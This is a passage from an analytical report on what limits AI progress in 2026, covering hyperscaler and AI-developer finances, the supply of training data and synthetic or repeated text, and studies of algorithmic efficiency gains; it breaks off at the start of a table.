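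| Company | Capital spending planned for 2026 | When Epoch AI's trend had spending overtake cash | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 2026 | negative |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion | early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | third quarter of 2027 | negative |

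Cash flow varies from quarter to quarter, and Amazon, for instance, collects much of its cash at the end of the year. But Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in the second quarter too.

Epoch AI found that all five companies are profitable, and increasingly so. They pay for a data centre at once, but their accounts spread the cost over its life. The source of money for new data centres has changed, however. The companies first drew on money that would have gone to shareholders, cutting share buybacks from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion in the same months of 2026, which freed $68 billion. They can't do that again, because there is little left to cut except $37 billion of dividends.

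The companies' next source of money is outside financing. Alphabet raised $29 billion of debt and about $12.4 billion from share sales, together several times its third-quarter shortfall. Microsoft, which had no shortfall, sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first in US dollars since 2017. FactSet (2026) expects external financing to play a prominent role for some time, along with leases and joint ventures that don't appear on the companies' balance sheets. Published debt figures will therefore understate what the companies owe. In July, The Next Web (2026) reported forecasts, compiled by Reuters, that the five companies' yearly capital spending will rise by about $534 billion from 2025 to 2027 and their cash from operations by only about $340 billion.

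### The accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic

Unlike most of the companies in that table, OpenAI and Anthropic have no profitable older business to draw on, so their accounts show more clearly what AI itself earns.

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on leaked audited accounts. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount according to Epoch AI. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that revenue was running at about $50 billion a year by the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's plan.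 Such a run rate extends revenue from a short period to a full year, and OpenAI has not explained how it calculates its own.

OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80 percent more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). It has also had trouble raising more, and cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. By 6 November, investors had put in about $11 billion. A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would cover nearly three years at the 2026 rate.

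In the first half of 2026, by contrast, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, and its revenue was $16.3 billion, fourteen times as much as a year before. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) takes these figures from the prospectus for the company's share offering. In the second quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or about $2.08 of revenue for each dollar of compute, up from about $0.70 at the end of 2025. Revenue rose another 45 percent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, growth that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers slow by the company's standards. Huxiu puts that quarter's revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's, which implies about $10 billion for OpenAI.

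In November Anthropic sold shares worth $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Together with the $122 billion of cash and short-term investments in the prospectus, that comes to more than $200 billion, enough to pay for nine years of compute at the second-quarter rate without any revenue from customers.

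But Anthropic does not intend to stay at that rate. Estimates of its compute commitments run from $542 billion to roughly $800 billion, depending on which leases and equipment purchases the analyst includes. Tully counts $630 billion, 70 percent of which Anthropic can't cancel. Its customers have committed to far less, and in June it had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue. About 80 percent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The company told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, but that it expects its growth rate to decline.

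### The loop from revenue to compute

A feedback loop underlies these figures. A better model attracts customers, investors see the revenue and put in more money, and the company spends that money on compute that helps it train a better model. Anthropic went through this loop quickly in 2026. Demand for its coding models raised its revenue run rate from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. It signed large contracts with Amazon and Google in April and raised $65 billion in late May.

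OpenAI's autumn shows how the loop can stall. The popularity of GPT-6 helped its revenue grow by nearly 50 percent in the third quarter, and it expected a run rate of $70 billion by the end of the year. But revenue was flat from about the end of September, early testers disliked GPT-6.2, and the funding round ran into difficulty. GPT-6.2 can't fully explain the flat revenue, because OpenAI didn't release it until 17 November. Competition probably played a part. If customers moved to Anthropic or Google, the money for compute went to another developer and the industry as a whole lost nothing.

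Suppliers also finance their customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell compute to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. The prospectus lists potential financing of $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). A supplier that lends to its customer can keep orders coming when banks are reluctant to lend, but it risks losses on both the loan and the orders if the customer's revenue disappoints.

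### If compute spending triples and revenue doubles

Some arithmetic shows how much the loop depends on revenue growth. Let a company spend C on compute and earn R in the first year. If compute spending triples every year and revenue doubles, the gap after t years is:

C × 3^t − R × 2^t

The table starts with OpenAI's figures for 2025, when it spent about $16.7 billion on compute (a third of Brockman's $50 billion) and had $13.1 billion of revenue. Sums are in billions of dollars, and the later years are an illustration rather than a forecast.

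| Year | Compute spending | Revenue, if it doubles | Gap | Share of compute that revenue doesn't cover | Gap if revenue tripled too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 17 | 13 | 4 | 22% | 4 |
| 2026 | 50 | 26 | 24 | 48% | 11 |
| 2027 | 150 | 52 | 98 | 65% | 32 |
| 2028 | 450 | 105 | 345 | 77% | 97 |

The gap grows more than sixfold in the first year and fourfold in the second. After that, its growth slows towards threefold a year because revenue becomes small compared with the cost of compute. In 2028 alone, the company would need more than four times what Anthropic raised in its record offering.

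OpenAI's revenue has grown faster than in the example, reaching about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But it also has to pay for staff, sales and other expenses, which helps explain why it expects to use $45 billion of cash this year rather than the example's $24 billion. For 2027, it forecasts using $40 billion. If compute spending tripled again to $150 billion, meeting that forecast would require revenue of at least $110 billion, more than twice the current run rate. OpenAI must therefore be counting on very fast revenue growth, slower growth in compute spending, or suppliers who let it pay later.

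A profitable developer would run into the same problem a little later. Under these growth rates, revenue per dollar of compute falls by a third every year. Anthropic's ratio would drop from 2.08 to 1.39 after one year and 0.92 after two, when its revenue would no longer cover its compute spending.

### Do investors fund whatever can be built?

The accounts can be read as showing that money is still plentiful and that physical supply limits growth. Microsoft is the strongest example. Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026* reports that the company had an $80 billion backlog of cloud orders that it couldn't fill for lack of power. It had spare cash and lenders willing to provide more, so an extra billion dollars would have done little for those customers. Anthropic's position is similar. While holding $122 billion, it told investors that the market for compute is "intensely competitive" and that suppliers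 might put their own needs first. Its shares traded 45 percent above the offer price in early December, so investors would evidently have supplied more than $81 billion.

The other reading is that the companies have used up their easy sources of money, and that capital will become the next limit if revenue slows. S&P Global reports that analysts expect five hyperscalers to account for 52 percent of capital spending by S&P 500 companies in 2028, up from 13 percent in 2020. Borrowers that large can push up the interest rates they pay. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that their borrowing could also make capital more expensive for other businesses. Investors have also become nervous. Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion of market value on 30 October, partly because of AI spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chip maker Intel.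 Shares in CoreWeave, which has to raise money for its own data centres, fell 12 percent the day after the news of OpenAI's flat revenue.

Analysts seem to expect a limit on spending. The consensus in Vanguard's figures is that hyperscaler spending will reach $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay at $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so the amount of new compute added each year would grow by about 30 percent if spending stayed flat, compared with about 2.2-fold if spending grew by 70 percent a year. In either case, the total stock of compute would keep rising and companies would go on training new models. The spending forecasts deserve some scepticism, though, because the consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

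The first reading fits 2026 better. The strongest companies raised what they asked for, and the one clear case of reluctance involves a developer whose revenue had stalled. Even in that case, difficulty raising money does not show that a project went unfunded. Capital would have become the binding limit for OpenAI if it gave up data-centre capacity that was ready to rent and that it expected to use profitably. The second reading concerns 2027 and 2028, when the commitments fall due, and the example above suggests that it would come true even if revenue doubled each year.

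### Figures to watch

Several published or partly published figures would help to separate the two readings.

| Figure | If physical supply binds | If money binds | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of renting an AI chip | rises | falls, and some chips stand idle | up about 30% in early 2026 |
| Orders for compute | customers wait for capacity | customers cancel or postpone | $80 billion backlog at Microsoft |
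| Fundraising | companies raise what they ask for | rounds shrink and interest rates rise | $81 billion for Anthropic; smaller target at OpenAI |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | holds steady or rises | falls | about 0.7 to 2.08 at Anthropic in two quarters |

The rental price is the most useful of these, but it would also fall if chip makers solved their memory shortage and supply caught up with demand. A fall in rental prices together with higher borrowing costs and cancelled orders would be much better evidence that money had run short.

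Anthropic's share offering is close to an experiment on whether money limits compute, because it gave one developer $81 billion at a known date. If the company's compute in 2027 rises well beyond what it had under contract in October, without a matching fall in other developers' compute, then money was the limit. If the money mostly pays for contracts the company had already signed, or raises the price of chips that someone else would have used, then the limit was the supply of compute.

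## Experiments on data: how much is left and what can replace it

A developer that obtains more compute also needs more data to use it well. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) gives a formula for how much, fitted to more than 400 training runs at the AI company DeepMind. Under this formula, there is also a limit to what a larger model can achieve with the same text.

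### A floor, a model term and a data term

The formula predicts pretraining loss L from the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that comes from the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from training on a limited amount of text in a single pass.

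Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the coloured points in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected version is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

As N grows without limit, the second term vanishes and the third stays where it was.

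| Parameters | Loss with 1 trillion tokens | Loss with 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.063 | 2.014 |
| 100 billion | 1.974 | 1.926 |
| 1 trillion | 1.935 | 1.886 |
| 10 trillion | 1.917 | 1.868 |
| unlimited | 1.902 | 1.854 |

A model trained on one trillion tokens cannot get its loss below 1.902, however large it is. With ten trillion tokens, a model of about 310 billion parameters reaches the same loss. Halving the data term, the part of the loss due to limited training data, takes 6.7 times as much text.

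The bottom rows are extrapolations, since the largest models in the original experiments had about 16 billion parameters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's loss predictions get less accurate the further they extend beyond the runs used to fit it. The floor has a standard error of 0.03 and, like any loss, depends on the text and the tokenizer.

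*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the formula's rule for dividing compute has held up better. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. Because α and β are nearly equal, the lowest loss for a fixed budget comes from raising N and D at nearly the same rate, and the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. Four times the compute therefore requires about twice the text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, while web text grows 3 percent a year.

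### How much public text exists

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, made the best-known forecast of when developers would use up public text written by people. They first expected high-quality text to run out by 2026, as Fortune (2024) reported, but moved the date back in a June 2024 revision.

To measure the web, they estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages with 7,000 bytes of text each, or roughly 440 trillion tokens at four bytes per token. Their median estimate was 510 trillion after allowing for the uncertainty in each figure.

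| Source | Trillions of tokens | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Pages that search engines index | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images, converted to tokens | 300 | not given |
| Video, converted to tokens | 1,350 | not given |

Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could usefully train on 10 to 40 percent of web text after removing duplicates, and that repeated passes could stretch that amount by up to about five times. Epoch AI put the resulting effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

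The largest data sets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, developers would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, in training runs of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. They would reach that point a year earlier if they *overtrained* their models, which means giving a smaller model more text than is optimal so that it costs less to run. Using posts and messages on closed platforms would delay that point by only about a year and a half, and would violate the privacy of the people who wrote them.

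The forecast period has now begun, and no developer is known to have used the whole stock. If xAI had spent all of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations on compute-optimal pretraining, it would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. A gigawatt of chips running for 100 days would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations and need 100 trillion tokens, or 220 trillion with fivefold overtraining, which is much closer to the limit. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations that Epoch AI thought feasible in 2030 would need about 800 trillion, well above the central estimate of the stock.

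A shortage of good text may already have reduced the gains from larger pretraining runs. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that this happened in 2025, while new techniques such as RL kept overall progress going. But pretraining loss at OpenAI has fallen unusually fast since early 2026, so text can't have been a hard limit there.

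### Repeating the same text

The cheapest substitute for new text is another pass, or *epoch*, over the old text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure how much repeated passes help. In one comparison, a model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than a model of the same size trained for one epoch on 178 billion unique tokens.

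A half-percent difference in loss can reflect a much larger difference in data, because loss changes slowly near its minimum. By the refitted formula above, the repeated run did about as well as one on 149 billion fresh tokens, which would make each repeated token worth nearly 80 percent of a new one.

Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D in the scaling law with an effective amount of data D′. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass, then:

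D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)), with R* ≈ 15

D′ never exceeds 16U, however many passes the developer makes. The formula also implies that repeating data can't do harm, although some of the paper's runs got worse with too many passes.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens more directly. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters with 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter and up to 16 passes over the data. For each size, they also trained models on a single pass of fresh data to find how much fresh text would have given the same loss.

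| Passes | Average value of a repeated token, from Muennighoff and colleagues' formula | Value that Chai and Xiong measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.87 to 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.81, in runs on 1 billion unique tokens |
| 8 | 0.80 | zero or below with 5 tokens per parameter, about 0.65 with 300 |

In both studies, a second pass over the same text is nearly as good as new text, but the value of repetition falls much faster in the later study. There, repeated tokens lost half their value after four or five passes at ordinary budgets, and after about ten when the model had 300 tokens per parameter. Repetition also harmed larger models more when the amount of text was fixed, and the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

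With 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted curves reach their lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes through the data, which takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Using more compute than that, whether for a larger model or more passes, raises the loss.

Their models were small, and two other papers suggest caution about applying the results to larger ones. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, overfit more to repeated data than ordinary models do. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out that a small test run and the full run repeat the same source at different rates. For example, a developer might have 10 billion tokens of textbooks and make them a tenth of the training mix. A test run on 10 billion tokens would use a tenth of the textbooks once, while a full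 run on 10 trillion tokens would go through all of them 100 times.

### Far more compute on a fixed data set

Kim and colleagues asked in 2025 how good a model could get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text, which is less than most companies would use for a test. Ordinary training reached a loss of 3.75 with the best choice of model size and number of passes over the text, and going beyond that made the loss worse.

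Their first change was stronger *weight decay*, a penalty that pulls a model's parameters towards zero and reduces memorisation of the training text. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this tuning, loss kept falling towards an estimated limit of 3.43 as models grew. Chai and Xiong used a single training recipe throughout, so similar tuning might remove part of the harm they saw from extra compute.

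The second change was to train several models separately and average their predictions, a method called *ensembling*. Extrapolating to ever larger models and ever larger ensembles gave an estimated limit of 3.17, which ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match. Because this estimate relies on one extrapolation built on another, the best ensemble actually trained is better evidence. That ensemble, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched ordinary training on 3.75 times as much text.

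If each of the five models made 16 passes, as Kim and colleagues' rule for ensembles implies, the whole ensemble took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as a compute-optimal single pass over the same text. Muennighoff and colleagues had similarly reached their best loss on 100 million tokens with about 7,000 times the compute of a single optimal pass. No developer can increase the compute of a frontier training run 10,000-fold, so most of this saving in data is unattainable for bulk web text, but it could matter much sooner for small, valuable collections. When Kim and colleagues gave an existing model further training in mathematics, eight models each trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three tests, against 39.2 percent for a model trained on the full 73 billion.

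Running an ensemble also takes more compute, because every member has to process every query. The group avoided most of the extra compute by having eight models generate text and training one small model on that text together with the original data. The small model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

More compute also changes which text is worth using. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered sample after enough passes through it. Some models even improved when the researchers added documents with shuffled words, apparently because it still helps to see which words occur together.

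A strict filter can discard about 99 percent of Common Crawl, so relaxing it would make much more text available. But Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on their full 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl would beat training on a moderately filtered one only at around 10³⁰ operations, five times the largest run Epoch AI expected to be feasible in 2030. Below that scale, developers have reason to filter, though less strictly as their compute budgets grow. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* likewise found that unfiltered text was better than many passes over strictly filtered text, with something in between probably best.

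### Text written by models

Models can produce text in almost any quantity. OpenAI's systems reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, which Villalobos and colleagues compared with the amount of high-quality text in Common Crawl. The worry is that training on generated text leads to *model collapse*. When Shumailov and colleagues trained several generations of models on the output of earlier ones, the text became more uniform and less realistic.

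Sampling explains part of the loss. A phrase that occurs once in a million sentences has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of a million. If it is absent, the next model isn't trained on it and can't pass it on, so rare words and unusual facts disappear first.

The replies keep human text in the training data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that training on self-generated text could then help in some settings, though Kim and colleagues object that the comparisons did not match compute or data. Kim and colleagues ran their own test with 200 million real tokens. A model of 300 million parameters generated new text, and a fresh model of the same size trained on both the new and the real text. It did much better than the first model and about matched the loss of 3.43 that they had estimated as the limit for a single, arbitrarily large model. So collapse seems to follow from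 replacing real text rather than adding to it. However, the experiment covered only one generation, so it gives little evidence about a web that slowly fills with unlabelled machine text.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) measured how well *rephrasing* existing documents can substitute for more real text. An existing model rewrote each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times in the style of an encyclopaedia, and a small model trained on a mix of originals and rewrites. Loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41 before levelling off, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long document raised this multiple to 1.64, and inserting passages of reasoning between the parts of the original raised it to 1.80. The gains also added to those from ensembling.

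These figures probably overstate the benefit of synthetic data. The rewriting model, Llama 3.1 8B, had learned from far more text than the 200 million tokens in the experiment, and some of that knowledge could have reached the small model through the rewrites. The researchers think this explains only part of the gain. A frontier developer has no stronger model to write its synthetic data, so it most needs to know whether the method works without one, which the researchers lacked the resources to test.

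Developers have adopted synthetic text for training. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, drawn from a 20 trillion token mix that included more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. About 6.5 trillion of those were rephrased web text, and the rest were mostly other languages and code. This shows that synthetic text is practical at scale. It is harder to say how much fresh human text it replaced without a second model trained only on the human part of the mix.

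### Tasks with checkable answers

RL needs a different kind of data. An *RL environment* consists of a task, the software in which the model works on it, and a check that scores the result. For example, the task might be to rebuild an existing program, and the check would compare the new program's behaviour with the original's. Each attempt produces a new scored record of the model's actions, so a developer can use compute to generate training data as long as it has suitable tasks.

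In RL, a model learns from a task only if it sometimes succeeds. If it makes 64 attempts with a 5 percent chance of success each time, it has a 96 percent chance of earning at least one reward, but if the chance is one in a million, it will almost certainly earn none. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) therefore describes the success of RL as partly a data breakthrough, because pretraining had made models good enough to earn some reward from the start. Developers who use RL still need text for pretraining, but RL can add a great deal of capability, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 suggests.

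Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A company may lack enough data of the kind it already has (quantity), better examples of the same skills (quality), or any examples of certain skills (coverage). For coding, developers can increase quantity by building more environments, which companies such as Mechanize make from real software. To improve quality, developers pay experts to produce examples, and OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for training.

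Training on expert examples brings a model roughly to the level of the best people. Above that level there is nobody to copy, so the developer has to create better data, for instance by letting a model think for much longer than usual and training the next one on the result. Forethought expects this to be slower but possible, since it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. The standard example is games, which DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, with the rules determining who had won.

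Forethought describes a further coverage problem, which arises as research produces new methods. Models know current AI methods well partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. A method invented by an AI system starts with no such literature, and a few machine-written papers won't make up for that while models need so many examples to learn. Forethought calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax" and expects it to slow progress without stopping it.

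That conclusion is based on argument rather than measurement. Forethought concedes that training data has already come close to expert level in several fields, and that if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the ceiling may not matter much.

### Data against model design, 2019 to 2025

In September 2026 Patel and Han published an experiment on how much of the past gain in pretraining came from data. They took one openly published model recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes, which covered architecture, optimiser and training settings, ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The data sets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a carefully filtered selection from the whole web.

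They trained combinations of the two at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, and chose the best model size for each. Loss was not useful for comparing models trained on different text, so they used the average score on OLMES, which consists of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. A tenfold efficiency gain means the newer version reaches the same score with a tenth of the compute.

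At 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain over the six years, or 1.51-fold a year, and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain, or 1.24-fold a year.

If the two gains multiplied, a 2025 model on 2025 data would need 44 times less compute than a 2019 model on 2019 data. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The gap suggests that the gains overlap somewhat, or that the estimates are noisier than they look. Patel and Han concluded that the gains were mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each model recipe and each data set explained 88 percent of the variation in scores across all 49 combinations. They ran each combination only once, and they expect the true uncertainty about model recipes to exceed their error bars, since the results depend on how well each recipe was tuned.

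Scale is a larger problem, because Grok 4 used 50 million times as much compute as the biggest of these runs. At 10¹⁹ operations, a compute-optimal model has around 290 million parameters and is trained on about 6 billion tokens, and even the 2019 data set was big enough to supply them without repetition. The experiment therefore measured the value of better text when text was plentiful, and couldn't show what happens when a developer runs short.

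Small models also gain most from careful data selection, because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that the advantage of filtering shrinks as compute grows and can eventually reverse. Meanwhile, some model improvements help only at scale, and others made large runs possible by keeping training stable. For both reasons, the 12.0 to 3.7 split would overstate data's contribution at the frontier.

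The tests probably favoured data too. They consist of general-knowledge questions in English, which suit models trained on the clean, educational web pages that modern filters select. Models trained on the Pile, a data set with court opinions, patents, scientific papers and code, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. The Pile models might have done better on a test of legal reasoning or programming.

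Even so, the result fits what others had suspected for different reasons. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. If so, the past rate of improvement is a poor guide to the future, because most of these data sets are selections from the same web crawl and a developer can pick the best pages only once. Later gains would have to come from new text, synthetic text or RL, none of which Patel and Han tested. Selecting data also takes compute and research time, since researchers train small models on each candidate set and compare the scores. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has noted that automated researchers could do much of this work.

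### Which data is scarce

Bulk text is the least urgent shortage. Enough existed for the largest known training runs, training on the same text twice reduces quality almost not at all, and rephrasing it stretches the supply somewhat further. A shortage of text could still limit training around 2028 if pretraining runs keep growing, and it already does in some areas. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists these as languages other than English, high-quality code, mathematics and medicine.

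Paying people to write more general text would not solve the data shortage. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Paying experts can be more worthwhile, because a few thousand good examples can be worth far more than the same amount of web text. The richest developers can hire bankers, doctors and engineers, so for them a shortage of expert data is mostly a matter of cost and the months it takes to organise the work. The shortage becomes harder to overcome once models are better than the experts.

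Tasks whose results are hard to check are probably the scarcest data, since neither money nor compute produces them quickly. A program passes or fails its tests within minutes, but it may take a year to learn whether someone chose a good research direction, and experts may still disagree then. Forethought notes that examples of coding are abundant while examples of good research judgement are rare, and that automating AI research might require environments for most parts of the job.

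How much this matters depends on *generalisation*, the extent to which skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work. Forethought describes it as still fairly limited. If it improves, training on mathematics and code could give models many of the skills that developers can't score directly. If it doesn't, developers will have to build data for each kind of work separately, and benchmark scores will understate the problem because benchmarks include only tasks that someone knew how to check.

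## Studies of past progress: do better algorithms depend on more compute?

Developers can improve a model by using more compute or by using the same compute more efficiently, and over the past decade most did both. To measure how much each contributed, researchers hold a score fixed and track how the compute needed to reach it changes over time.

Researchers call the compute saved by better methods a *compute-equivalent gain*. Treating this gain as a single number assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Recent experiments suggest that this assumption is wrong for the most important methods, and that part of the gain credited to algorithms would not have appeared if training runs had stayed small.

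### Holding a score fixed

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered more than 200 published evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law that allowed for methods to improve over time. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. The 95 percent interval was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Still, growth in compute contributed more to performance over the period than better algorithms did.

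The estimate covers only training and ends before reasoning models appeared. Many newer studies instead measure the cost of running a model, because companies publish their prices but not most of their training budgets.

### What a fall in price includes

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 percent at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

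The price of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 75-fold a year, and two years later it falls by 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or when investors cover a company's losses.

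Some of the fall in the price per answer depends on using more compute for training. A developer can lower running costs by overtraining a small model or training it on the output of a large one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the part of the fall that came from algorithms by using the prices of open-weight models, whose margins are presumably thinner because several companies can host the same model. Tadepalli reports that they found chip performance per dollar rose about 1.3-fold a year. That left a 3.2-fold yearly gain from algorithms on GPQA Diamond, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. The 3.2-fold estimate is close to the 2.8-fold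 that Ho and colleagues found for training, but it is based on a small set of models over about a year and a half.

The choice of price index matters at least as much. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. When Zhu compared each model's price with its own earlier price, as statistical agencies do for software, prices fell about 10 percent a year. Adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, prices roughly halved each year. The cost per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. The 13-fold figure can still be right, since it follows the cheapest model able to reach an old score, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole market.

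Zhu also found that the quality adjustment is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Removing those whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models, but it shifted the estimated yearly price change by two-thirds of the main estimate.

### Methods that help little at small scale

Fixed-score estimates give total progress but don't show which inventions produced it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for these inventions by *ablation*, replacing one part of a model with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needs. They started with a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and varied the activation function, the encoding of word order, the normalisation of signals between layers, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser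 (the rule that adjusts the parameters).

Most of these changes saved less than half the compute, and common learning-rate schedules hardly differed. Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the Transformer appeared in 2017. All the changes together, including the move from the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, so the improvements overlap. Multiplying the 7.9-fold gain by published estimates for mixture-of-experts models (2-fold), better data (3-fold) and better tokenizers (1.6-fold) gave a total of about 76-fold. The trend that Ho and colleagues estimated implies about 22,000-fold for the same period, which left a factor of 290 to explain.

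The group then tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, starting at 1.6 million parameters, and compared how loss fell as compute rose. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A Transformer with the older components improved with scale at nearly the same rate as the modern one, so the changes made since 2017 seem to help about equally at every size.

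The table below shows the breakdown when these curves are extended to 2023 budgets, about 1.3 × 10²² operations. The *Kaplan rule* is a 2020 recommendation that gave large models too little data. The Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter replaced it in 2022.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of all doublings | Does the gain grow with compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
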